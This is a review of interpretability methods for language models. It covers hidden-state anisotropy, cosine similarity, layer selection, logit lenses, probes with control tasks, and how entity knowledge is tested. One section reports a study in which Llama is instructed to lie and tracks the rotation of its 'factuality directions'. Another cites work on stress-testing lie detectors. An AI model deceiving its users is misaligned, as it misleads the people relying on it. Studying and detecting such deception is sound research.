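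Godey and colleagues base their proposed mechanism on attention, in which each position produces a query vector and a key vector. The dot product of one position's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. As a version of BERT trained, its average query and average key came to point in similar or opposite directions. This made the dot products larger in magnitude, which lets attention focus on a few tokens. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they show only a correlation. The vectors in MiT, one of the image transformers they tested, were evenly spread, so calling an uneven spread "inherent" seems too strong.

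Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found further exceptions in the large Pythia models. They conclude that training adjusts these models' final layer normalisation to produce an even spread. Layer normalisation is a step that rescales the numbers in each state.

*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) reports that a single direction dominates the hidden states of Pythia-1.4B, while those of Mamba-1.4B, which uses a running summary of the text instead of attention, are spread much more evenly. This seems to contradict the point above, but the paper measures states between layers, so the final normalisation could still even them out. A model with 1.4 billion parameters may also be too small to show the effect that Machina and Mercer describe.

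Jamba2 provides a more controlled comparison because its attention and Mamba layers belong to one model and were trained on the same data. The dominant direction's share of the variance rose after each attention layer and fell over the Mamba layers that followed. This is better evidence that attention contributes, but the attention layers also include an MLP, which could be responsible for some of the change.

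Anisotropy may also depend on how training proceeds. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied ten models at different stages of training. They used PCA on early hidden states to find a few main directions, then measured how strongly the gradient, the signal used to adjust a model's weights, pointed along them. Early in training, these directions often received at least ten times as much of the gradient's energy as the same number of other directions. The effect was usually weaker later, and they suggest that anisotropy forms early and then persists.

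Some of this concentration is expected. The gradient for a layer's weights is a sum of products with the hidden states, so directions in which the states vary most tend to receive large gradients whether or not anything unusual is happening. A comparison with directions of similar variance would be more informative. The timing is also uncertain. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that tokens' nearest neighbours in Pythia settle within the first 4% of training, but the overall spread takes much longer to settle.

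The evidence suggests that attention often contributes to anisotropy but doesn't make it inevitable. Researchers therefore have to measure each model's baseline similarity rather than infer it from the type of model.

### Is an even spread always better?

The answer depends partly on the measure. In 2022, Rudman and colleagues criticised average cosine and several other measures and proposed IsoScore instead. Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropy Cliffs*, describe how it works. The first step is to find the variance along each of the $d$ directions identified by PCA. The list of variances, scaled to length $\sqrt d$, is a vector $v$, and its distance from a perfectly even list of ones is

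$$\delta=\frac{\lVert v-\mathbf{1}\rVert}{\sqrt{2(d-\sqrt d)}}$$

This score is 0 if the variance is the same in every direction and 1 if it all lies in one direction. IsoScore reverses the scale, so 1 means a perfectly even spread.

IsoScore ignores the average vector, which largely determines the average cosine, so the two measures can give opposite results. The points (11, 0), (9, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an average cosine of 0.99, but their variance is the same in both directions, so IsoScore is 1. If half of a set of points lie at (5, 0) and half at (−5, 0), the average cosine is 0 and IsoScore is 0. Centring would remove the high cosines in the first set but wouldn't change the second, because its mean is already zero.

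Mickus and colleagues argued in 2024 that an even spread can also conflict with clustering. If every mention of 20 entities lay exactly at its entity's average, the vectors would vary along at most 19 directions. Forcing them to spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions would break up the groups. The conflict is weaker with several thousand entities, because their averages could spread over all the dimensions.

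Coskun and colleagues observed this trade-off in five models answering multiple-choice questions. In the middle or later layers, IsoScore peaked and then dropped sharply, and states for questions with the same answer letter began to cluster. In Qwen3-8B, on one set of science questions, the accuracy of answers read directly from the hidden state rose from 33% at layer 23 to 96% at layer 24. Preventing the drop in IsoScore reduced accuracy, although the intervention might also have damaged other information in the state. Grouping states by a few answer letters is also much simpler than matching them to thousands of entities.

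According to Timkey and van Schijndel, Cai and colleagues (2021) found vectors that were spread unevenly overall, in separate clusters, but evenly within each cluster. A single average for the whole corpus would then describe the vectors poorly, and subtracting it would not remove what the members of each cluster share.

A model can have a high average cosine without having lost information. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a small Llama model that had received different additional training. The version with the highest average cosine generally did best when they trained classifiers on its vectors, for example to tell whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. A classifier can learn to ignore a component that all the vectors share. Even when it receives only the cosine, it can learn that 0.9 is a low value for a particular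 model.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz likewise found that the dominant direction was no more useful in transformers than in Mamba models for identifying the objects of Wikidata relations. Removing the top directions lowered a probe's accuracy by similar amounts in both. However, they took each hidden state from the last token of the object, so the probe may have recognised the object's name without using any facts about it.

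### Input embeddings are a separate case

All these measurements are of hidden states after at least one layer. A model's input embeddings can be spread very differently. In XLNet, the average cosine similarity between random tokens was 0.04 at layer 0 (the input embeddings) and 0.98 at layer 11.

Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the input embeddings of six recent models. The table lists the models from highest to lowest average cosine between pairs of embeddings, along with the length of each model's average vector.

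| Model | Average cosine | Length of average vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Multiplying all of a model's vectors by 100 would make their average 100 times as long without changing any cosine. Shravan concludes from the lengths of the averages that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times as anisotropic as the next model, leaving out SmolLM2, but its average cosine is only 0.05, lower than Llama's. If all of a model's vectors had the same length $r$, the formula $\lVert\mu\rVert^2/r^2$ would give $r \approx 98$ for GPT-OSS-120B and $r \approx 3$ for SmolLM2. The large average in GPT-OSS-120B therefore seems to come mostly from long vectors, and SmolLM2 has the strongest shared direction of the six models.

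These low cosines are no guarantee that the same models' hidden states are evenly spread.

### What should a claim based on cosine similarity report?

A cosine of 0.93 between two mentions is impossible to interpret alone. Readers also need to know:

- which vectors the researcher compared, including the model, the layer and whether they came before or after the final normalisation
- the average cosine of random tokens in the same layer
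- the cosines for harder comparisons, such as different entities with the same name, in similar sentence positions
- how much of the score comes from the largest few dimensions, and whether the result survives without them
- the results before and after centring and standardising, with the corpus used to calculate the averages.

The corpus used to compute the averages should be broad and separate from the test texts. If it contained only articles about the country Georgia, the average would include much of what mentions of Georgia have in common, and centring would remove that shared information.

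Suppose that two mentions of the country Georgia have a cosine of 0.93, while random tokens average 0.90. The earlier formula removes the shared component and gives a cosine of (0.93 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90), or 0.3. If mentions of the country have an average cosine of 0.94 with mentions of the US state, the formula gives 0.4. The mentions of different places score higher, so the raw cosine provides no evidence that the model separates them. If standardising reversed the order, a few high-variance dimensions would have hidden a difference already present in the vectors.

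## How do layer and token position change the result?

A cosine similarity or a probe's score describes hidden states from one layer and one token position. The result can reverse at another layer or position, so a claim like "the model separates Georgia the country from Georgia the state" is incomplete without the layer and token position.

### Why an early word can't reflect a later clue

In a model that generates text, no layer can add information from later positions. The state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ is therefore a function of the text up to that point:

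$$h_t^{(\ell)}=f_\ell(x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Adding layers changes $f_\ell$, but the vector at position $t$ still can't depend on the next token, $x_{t+1}$. If one text begins "Georgia beat Portugal" and another begins "Georgia beat Alabama", the vectors at "Georgia" are identical at every layer. The vectors can first differ according to which Georgia is meant at "Portugal" and "Alabama".

Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, used a standard set of sentence pairs that share a word, where the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. In 14.3% of the noun cases and 19.2% of the verb cases, the word came first in its sentence, so the model had no context for it.

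### Repeating the sentence

One remedy, which Sakata and colleagues used, is to give the model the sentence twice and take the vectors from the second copy. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, call these vectors echo embeddings. They tested the method on Mistral-7B with pairs of sentences that began identically but had endings that were either paraphrases of each other or different in meaning. They averaged the vectors over only the shared beginning, and the results were usually more alike when the endings were paraphrases. Since the beginnings were identical, the difference must have come from the endings.

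Repeating the sentence raised Mistral-7B's average score on a benchmark of embedding tasks by nearly 10 points without further training, and by about 0.7% when Springer and colleagues trained the model for such tasks. The sentence's last token also has access to every word, but accuracy with this token fell when they added one random token to the end of each sentence, while averages over the second copy remained accurate.

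Repetition also changes what a result means. If the hidden states at the second "Georgia" differ between the two places, the model can tell them apart after reading the whole sentence. It may not have done so at the first "Georgia", and it could not have if the clue came later. Sakata and colleagues' entity scores therefore measure what the model can distinguish with the full sentence available.

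The model can also predict the next word in the second copy by copying it from the first, so the states for "bank" in "the bank of the river" and "the bank to save money" might differ because "of" follows one and "to" follows the other. To rule this out, a researcher needs sentence pairs in which the word keeps its meaning but the words after it change.

### The best layer depends on the position

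Liu and colleagues measured how well cosine similarity separated same-meaning from different-meaning pairs in each of Llama-2's 32 layers. Guessing would score 50%, and people score 80%.

| Source of the vector | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The word, with the sentence given once | 11 | 63.6% |
| The word in the second copy | 8 | 68.1% |
| The final colon of a prompt asking for the word's meaning "in one word" | 21 | 72.7% |
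| The word in BERT-large, which has 24 layers | 22 | 71.0% |

Accuracy at the word itself rose in the lower layers and then fell, while accuracy at the colon kept improving into the later layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the lower layers determine what the current word means and the higher layers predict the next one. The word after the colon expresses the meaning, so a late layer at the colon is a good place to find it.

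They checked this by reading the state one token before the target word in the second copy. Accuracy there also rose with depth, so in a phrase like "the bank", a late state at "the" can contain information about the meaning of "bank". BERT fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, which may be why its late layers still work well at the word itself.

These results are for standardised vectors. Without standardising, the best layers in the first three rows were 6, 9 and 28, and accuracy was 1.6 to 3.6 points lower. With 1,400 test pairs, an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so small differences between neighbouring layers mean little. The range of layers 6 to 11 of Llama-2, at the word itself, is a safer summary than any one number.

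The best cosine cut-off for deciding that two uses have the same meaning also varied by layer. In the second copy, it was 0.95 at layer 1 and 0.35 at layer 8, so a cosine of 0.5 would count as a different meaning at layer 1 but the same meaning at layer 8.

### Vectors that reconverge while predictions diverge

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared what happens to an ambiguous word's vectors with what happens to the model's predictions. Depending on the model, they used 156 to 167 sentence pairs with homonyms, such as "bank", and 86 to 94 pairs in which a word has an older and a newer meaning, such as "mouse". The table gives the typical cosine distance between the vectors for a homonym's two uses. The last row is a control in which an unambiguous word changes position, as "cat" does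 between "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat".

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, control | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

In all three models, the vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partway back together, although in Qwen the distance rose again in the last layer. Words with related meanings followed the same pattern.

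To compare predictions, Scott and colleagues applied the logit lens at each layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sentences' distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D(P\parallel Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

This measure is 0 if the predictions are identical. For homonyms in GPT-2, it averaged 2.1 in the early layers, 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late layers. It was also highest in the late layers of the other two models. Scott and colleagues conclude that the late layers still distinguish the meanings, but in a form that cosine similarity largely misses.

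The rise and fall may not be due to ambiguity, because the control distances also rise and fall. In Llama, the homonym distance is about 2.4 times the control distance in the middle layers and 2.5 times in the late ones, so the homonym vectors do not reconverge relative to the control. The control sentences also share all their words, whereas the homonym sentences share few, so a stricter control would put an unambiguous word in two unrelated sentences.

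Some test sentences give the clue to the target word's meaning only after the word itself. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the model has processed only "The bank" when it reaches the target word. Scott and colleagues kept the pair "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" for all three models, but the two sentences are identical up to and including "pen", so the distance between the two "pen" vectors must be 0 in every layer.

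Anisotropy could also explain part of the late fall in GPT-2, where Ethayarajh found that the vectors of even random words become almost parallel in the last layer. Scott and colleagues did not correct for this, but they cite a 2025 study by Matthew Ma and colleagues that used a corrected measure and still found that the separation of homonyms in Llama and Qwen models rises and then falls.

### How much of the late divergence is real?

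Scott and colleagues kept a pair only if the divergence between its next-token predictions was above 0.5, so this selection accounts for some of the late divergence. This may not matter much, because at least 82% of the 190 candidate homonym pairs passed. The activation patching experiment used a stricter filter, with a divergence above 1 and less than 40% overlap between the most likely tokens.

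The logit lens is a bigger concern. It applies the model's final step to layers that the model never trained to feed into it. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, note that this can give unreliable results, because intermediate layers may encode information along different directions from the last one. They used the tuned lens, which first corrects each layer's state with a learned map:

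$$\text{logit lens: } W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\qquad\text{tuned lens: } W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

Here $W_U$ converts a state into a score for each token, and Norm is the model's final normalisation. $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are trained to make each layer's predictions match the model's final ones. Scott and colleagues preferred the ordinary logit lens because this training may make the lens miss intermediate content and show the eventual output instead.

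However, their description of the logit lens includes $W_U$ but not the normalisation. Leaving it out would make the divergence depend on the length of the hidden states, which usually grows with depth. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of (2, 1) in one sentence and (1, 2) in the other. The divergence is 0.46. If both states become ten times as long, the scores are (20, 10) and (10, 20), and the divergence rises to 10.0, although the cosine stays at 0.8. Growing length alone could therefore make the divergence rise. It might also explain why some late-layer predictions in Llama were so close to certain that the divergence was infinite. Repeating the measurement with normalised states would show whether length is the cause.

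In the patching experiment, which doesn't depend on the logit lens, Scott and colleagues copied the target word's state from one sentence into the other and let the model finish. They then counted how many of the model's ten most likely tokens matched those of the source sentence. The overlap was 23% to 34% for early layers, 66% to 79% for middle layers and 95% to 97% for late layers. So although the late states are closer together, they must still differ in ways that determine the output.

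Replacing a word's state at the last layer almost inevitably replaces the model's prediction, whether or not the word is ambiguous, because the model predicts the next token from that state. The middle layers are more informative because the word's own state already carries most of the information that makes the two predictions differ. But patching moves everything that differs between the sentences, including grammar and topic, so it can't show that the difference in meaning is responsible.

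### Middle layers and whole texts

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) also recommend middle layers in *Layer by Layer*, but for representing whole texts. They tested every layer of several models, including Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba and BERT, on 32 tasks such as grouping documents by topic. The best intermediate layer beat the final one by 2% to 16% on average, and it was often about halfway through the model.

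One proposed explanation for why intermediate layers outperform the last layer is compression. In Pythia, the vectors of a text's tokens become less varied in the middle layers, which may remove irrelevant detail. Compression can't be the full explanation, because BERT's intermediate layers also outperform its last layer, and BERT shows little compression. The result is also limited evidence about matching names to entities, because a layer that is good at identifying texts about football could still confuse two footballers with the same surname.

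Other layers have worked best for other tasks. Vulić and colleagues got their best word vectors by averaging BERT's lower layers, while Morand and colleagues recovered names best from middle layers.

### Directions that turn with depth

The direction that represents a distinction can also depend on the layer. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. For each layer and instruction, they subtracted the average state for false statements from the average for true ones, and called the result a factuality direction.

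In the layers where the two kinds of statement first separated, the honest and lying directions were nearly parallel. They began to diverge around layer 9, became perpendicular, and ended up almost opposite. The same happened when the model had to agree with a user's false opinion, and when it had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint.

Yang and colleagues describe this as a rotation, in which the model first represents the facts and then transforms them to fit the instruction. A simpler account is possible. Suppose that a state contains a truth component $u$ and an answer component $v$ at right angles to it, where $v$ represents whether the model is about to answer "true" or "false". An honest model's answer agrees with the truth, so the factuality direction is $u+v$. A lying model's answer is the reverse, which gives $u-v$. The cosine between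 them is

$$\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

If the truth component $u$ has length 3 and the answer component $v$ has length 1, the cosine is 0.8. If $u$ shrinks to 1 and $v$ grows to 3, the cosine is −0.8. The measured direction would seem to rotate even though neither component had turned. Yang and colleagues excluded trials in which the model failed to follow the instruction, so the answer always matched the truth under one instruction and contradicted it under the other. The two explanations therefore predict the same result.

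They also replaced the outputs of a few middle-layer attention heads in honest runs with averages from lying runs. This shifted the model's answers and rotated the factuality direction. They conclude that the two effects probably share a cause, but do not claim that the rotation causes the lying.

These comparisons all pair two instructions within the same layer, so they don't show how the honest direction at layer 10 relates to the honest direction at layer 25. Someone who wants to reuse a direction in another layer has to test that separately.

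### Which layers suit which question?

The table collects results from models with different numbers of layers, so the layer numbers are not directly comparable.

| Question | Where studies found it | Model | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word form | Strongest in the first layer (Ait Hou and Hwa) | GPT-2 | Overlap between active neurons |
| Word form, from several tokens | Layers 5–7 of 32 (Kaplan and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B | Writing out the word from its last token |
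| Sense | Layers 6–11 of 32 at the word, 21–28 at a prompt's final colon (Liu and colleagues) | Llama-2 | Cosine similarity |
| Sense | Middle layers (Scott and colleagues) | GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-32B | Cosine distance between two uses |
| Entity identity | Layers 6–8 of 32 (Sakata and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B | Closeness to the entity's average |
| Entity identity | Layers 0–5 of 28 (Yona and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | Most stable single neuron |
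| Relation (left or right) | Early layers (Yang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Linear probe |
| Next word | Late layers, with early guesses mostly replaced (Gupta and colleagues) | Pythia-6.9B | Tuned lens |

In *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) compare uses of a word such as "current" in physics and economics articles. They use layer 0 as a built-in check because the word's starting vectors at that layer can differ only by position.

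The row for the next word averages over easy and hard predictions. In Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that more than 75% of the first layer's top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, and later layers replaced about 80% of those predictions. The models they studied reached their final predictions earlier for words like "the" than for nouns and verbs. When the answer to a factual question had several tokens, the first one appeared in a much later layer than the rest.

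No row covers a knowledge-base relation such as "capital of". The left-or-right result is the closest, but the model could get that relation from the prompt without using any stored facts.

### The bias from reporting the best layer

Many of these studies test every layer and report the best one. If they use the same data to choose the layer and to score it, the score will tend to be too high. Suppose a probe that has learned nothing is tested on 100 mentions, half about Georgia the country and half about the US state. Its expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard error of 5 points. With one such probe for each of 32 layers and independent errors, the best would score about 60% on average. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so the real bias is usually smaller.

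The bias also distorts comparisons. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that comparing a deep model's best layer with a one-layer baseline gives the model many chances to score well and the baseline only one. Comparing the best intermediate layer with the final layer is unfair in the same way. If all 24 layers were equally good, one of the first 23 would still score highest 96% of the time. Skean and colleagues' results are more convincing because the best layers cluster around the middle, whereas chance would scatter them.

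Choosing the layer on the test data inflates scores, but estimates of this bias vary widely. In language models, *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that it added 0.001 to 0.019 to accuracy, and *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found at most 0.010. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studied models of brain recordings, found that it raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in one case. In 9 of the 36 cases in that study, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the output only because of this bias. In another 11, the advantage was real, but the largest one also appeared in a model with random weights, so training had not produced it.

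A sounder procedure for the two Georgias would be:

1. Divide the texts into three sets, keeping sentences from the same article together.
2. Train a probe for each layer on the first set.
3. Choose the layer with the best score on the second set.
4. Report that layer's score on the third set, along with the scores of all the other layers.

With little data, cross-validation can replace a separate validation set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly trained on four-fifths of the training data, scored each layer on the remaining fifth, and chose the earliest layer with the highest average score. To support a claim about entities in general, the researcher should choose the layer using some entities and test it on others. If the researcher chooses the layer using the test data, its score is best treated as an upper bound, as in *Knowing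 When Not to Answer* (2026).

Choosing the layer on separate data removes the inflation, but that layer can still be wrong for a different kind of text. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the usual selection on validation data picked layer 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for one probe. That probe scored between 0.29 and 0.51 on five test sets, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means every ranking is backwards. At layer 36, the same kind of probe scored 0.96 on one test set and 0.00 on another. Researchers therefore have to choose the layer on data that resembles the texts they will use it on.

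## When does a match show what the model knows?

Suppose that a researcher has chosen the layer on separate data, and that the hidden states at "Georgia" still separate the country from the US state. It is tempting to conclude that the model knows the country. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The model's hidden states separate mentions of the country from mentions of other entities.
2. The separation doesn't come from the probe, the spelling of the names or the similarity measure.
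3. The model uses the separation when it produces text.
4. Therefore, the model knows the country.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "knows" means. Safavi and Koutra observe that studies set their own standards for what a model should "know" and so reach different conclusions. The word can refer to at least three abilities:

| Ability | A test for the country Georgia |
|---|---|
| Telling which entity a text means | The states at "Georgia" differ between "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia" and "Atlanta is the capital of Georgia" |
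| Recalling facts about the entity | The model names the lari as the currency in answer to some question |
| Stating those facts under every name | The model also names the lari when the question says "Sakartvelo" |

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. If a story has two invented neighbours called Georgia, a model might keep them apart without having stored any facts about either. Conversely, Pythia-12B gave the right occupation for David Guetta but not for Jack Back, which is another name he uses. The three premises are mainly about telling entities apart, so even if all three are true, the model may know few facts about the country Georgia, or fail to state them when a question calls it Sakartvelo.

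### Separate from what?

A clustering test can find confusions only between the entities in its dataset. For example, Sakata and colleagues note that their test would miss a model's confusion of Barack Obama with Michelle Obama if the dataset included only one of them. The best reply is to add the entities most likely to cause confusion. The premise then narrows to the claim that the model's internal states separate the country from the US state and from the other entities in the test.

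Namesakes from similar settings make good test cases. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports that its system wrongly merged two noblewomen called Eleonora Gonzaga. One was the mother of a duke of Urbino and died in 1550, and the other married Emperor Ferdinand II in 1622. A test that compared either woman only with footballers and rivers would not reveal such confusion.

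Hidden states may also separate two entities in informative sentences but not when the model has only the name. Models' answers showed a similar dependence on context in *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a study of people in the history of the Mongol world. It includes five cases in which two different people have identical names. All five models it tested got every case wrong when they saw only the names. With evidence from historical sources, one model got four right and declined to answer the fifth.

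### Could the probe have learned the answer by itself?

Researchers train probes on labelled examples, so a probe may memorise which words go with which labels instead of reading a property from the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was to identify each word's part of speech, out of 45 options, from ELMo's hidden states. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence. These labels follow no linguistic pattern, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

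$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did about equally well on the real task. But the largest one could learn random labels almost as easily, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that the states encode parts of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may be more accurate because it makes the word itself easier to identify.

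Memorised words can inflate a probe's score even when the test pairs are new. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) describe a 2020 experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether one word names a category that includes another, as "animal" includes "dog". Accuracy was above 90% when one word of each test pair had appeared in the training data, but below 60% when neither had. A probe for countries should therefore be tested on country names absent from its training data, as well as on new sentences.

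The original control task doesn't work for the two Georgias, because it would give every "Georgia" the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes this criticism using "love", which can be a noun or a verb but would have only one label in the control task. One solution is to base the random labels on something else that the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used position, giving all states at the same point in a chain of reasoning one random label. For the two Georgias, a researcher could give each source article a random label. If the probe learns these labels well enough to apply them to new mentions from the same articles, it can recognise articles, and may be doing so in the real task too.

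Hidden states may encode a property even when the probe's selectivity is low. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that the states may contain information that helps with the control task, such as the identity of the word, in which case high accuracy on that task is not due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Labels that the probe has to memorise take more bits.

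The other alternative explanations in the second premise are easier to rule out. Spelling can't explain why a model separates two entities with the same name, and standardising the vectors shows whether a few large dimensions produced the result.

### Do hidden states predict what a model gets right?

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tried to predict how much a model knows about an entity before it answers any questions. They gave the model the text "This document describes" followed by the entity's name, and averaged the states at the name's last token from three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model. A simple probe used this average to predict the share of questions about the entity that the model would answer correctly. Pythia-12B, for example, actually answered 67% of 12 questions about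 George Washington correctly.

The experiment used 3,472 entities with about five questions each, and tested the probe on entities left out of its training data. Across six models, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the models' accuracy. The number of views of an entity's Wikipedia page had a much weaker correlation with accuracy, at 0.25 to 0.32. The hidden states therefore contain information related to what the model can recall, although the probe's predictions explain only about 34% to 46% of the variation in accuracy between entities.

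A probe's prediction of how accurately a model will answer questions about an entity is better evidence of factual knowledge than a clustering score, but it isn't evidence about particular facts. Gottesman and Geva note that a predicted accuracy of 55% for Napoleon doesn't show whether the model can name his military academy. The probe may also rely partly on the type of entity. When they trained a version on scores for individual tokens, "Senator" and "Players" raised the predicted accuracy for Pythia-12B, which answered questions about politicians and athletes more accurately than average. Comparing the probe with one given only the entity's type would show how much its predictions depend on type.

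The probe's score also can't be used to separate knowledge of facts from knowledge of names. Each question came in several versions, some using other names for the entity, and an answer counted as correct if any version produced it. A model that recognised only one of an entity's names could therefore still get full marks.

### Information that the model doesn't use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode a property. Even then, the model may not use that property. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, the second is 1 when "Georgia" means the country and −1 when it means the US state, and later layers use only the first. A probe could perfectly distinguish the two Georgias using the second number, but changing that number would not affect the model's output.

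Real models can also lose information before they answer. When Gottesman and Geva trained Llama-2-7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity, it got worse at questions about other entities, but the scores their probe gave those entities hardly changed. They examined 85 entities with this pattern, for which accuracy had fallen from 50% to 24%. Copying the states for the name from an intermediate layer into the second-to-last layer, bypassing the layers between, brought accuracy back to within about one point of its original level, on average. They conclude that the later layers had suppressed information that the states still contained. Because they chose entities that showed the pattern, the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often.

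Timing can cause a similar failure. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) cites work by Biran and colleagues on questions with an unstated intermediate entity, such as the currency of the country whose capital is Tbilisi. The models identified the intermediate entity in early layers but took the second step late. Copying a later state back into an earlier layer, which gives the model more layers to work with, corrected up to 66% of previously wrong answers.

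The best way to test whether a model uses the information in its states is to change the states and see whether the output changes. Yona and colleagues intervened on single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B and removed or restored facts about particular people and places. This is stronger evidence of use than a correlation, such as Sakata and colleagues' finding that answers agreed 71% of the time across an organisation's similar names and 39% across dissimilar ones.

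Interventions need careful interpretation too. Cárdenas Piepereit tested three small models to see whether the states formed by a description that doesn't name an object contain information about the object's name. Copying the states from the whole description into another prompt made the name more likely. Copying the state from a single position halfway through the model had a weak effect, and a method that inserts the state into a prompt and reads the model's next word did little better than chance. Copying all the description's states is almost the same as giving the model the description, so the stronger result doesn't show that any one vector stands for the object.

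### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs that a model recognises an entity. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest. They used sparse autoencoders to find features at the name's last token that were active for most known entities and few unknown ones, or the reverse. The best features distinguished known from unknown entities across all four types and came from middle layers.

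These features affect what the model does. When the researchers added the direction of the unknown-entity feature to the hidden states of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, so the size of the disturbance could partly explain the refusals. But removing the same direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, which supports the researchers' interpretation. In one example, adding the known-entity feature made the model invent an answer about a made-up player called Wilson Brown.

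The unknown-entity feature also reduced attention from later positions to the name, even for known entities. Some attention heads normally carry facts from the name to the position where the answer begins. If these heads attend less to the name, facts in its hidden state may not reach the answer.

A known-entity feature that is active for both LeBron James and San Francisco can't show which entity the model has recognised. Its activation also depends on how the name is spelled. "Michael Jordan" activated the known-entity feature, while "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-entity feature, although most readers would recognise the misspelling. The known-entity feature is therefore better evidence that the model recognises a name than that it recognises the person however the name is spelled.

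### Early tests of language models as knowledge bases

Two older studies illustrate why a correct answer is also limited evidence. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2020) trained models to memorise statements made from Wikidata facts, such as where a person was born, and compared three ways for the models to answer. The table shows the accuracy of each for a million facts.

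| Representation | What the model produces | 1 million possible entities | 6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | A vocabulary item that belongs to one entity | 97% | Too slow to run |
| Surface form | The entity's name, token by token | 92% | 90% |
| Continuous | A vector, matched to the nearest entity vector | 85% | 79% |

Symbolic and continuous answers each identify a single entity, but training a model to produce them requires text already linked to a knowledge base. Surface-form answers don't require linked text, but an answer such as "Georgia" could refer to either the country or the US state. Today's chat models answer with names, so they have the same limitation.

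Heinzerling and Inui measured accuracy on the facts the models had trained on, to find out how much the models could store. The models could retrieve a stored fact from different wording without further training if the new wording was very similar. Otherwise, they needed further training on 5 to 100 examples of the new wording.

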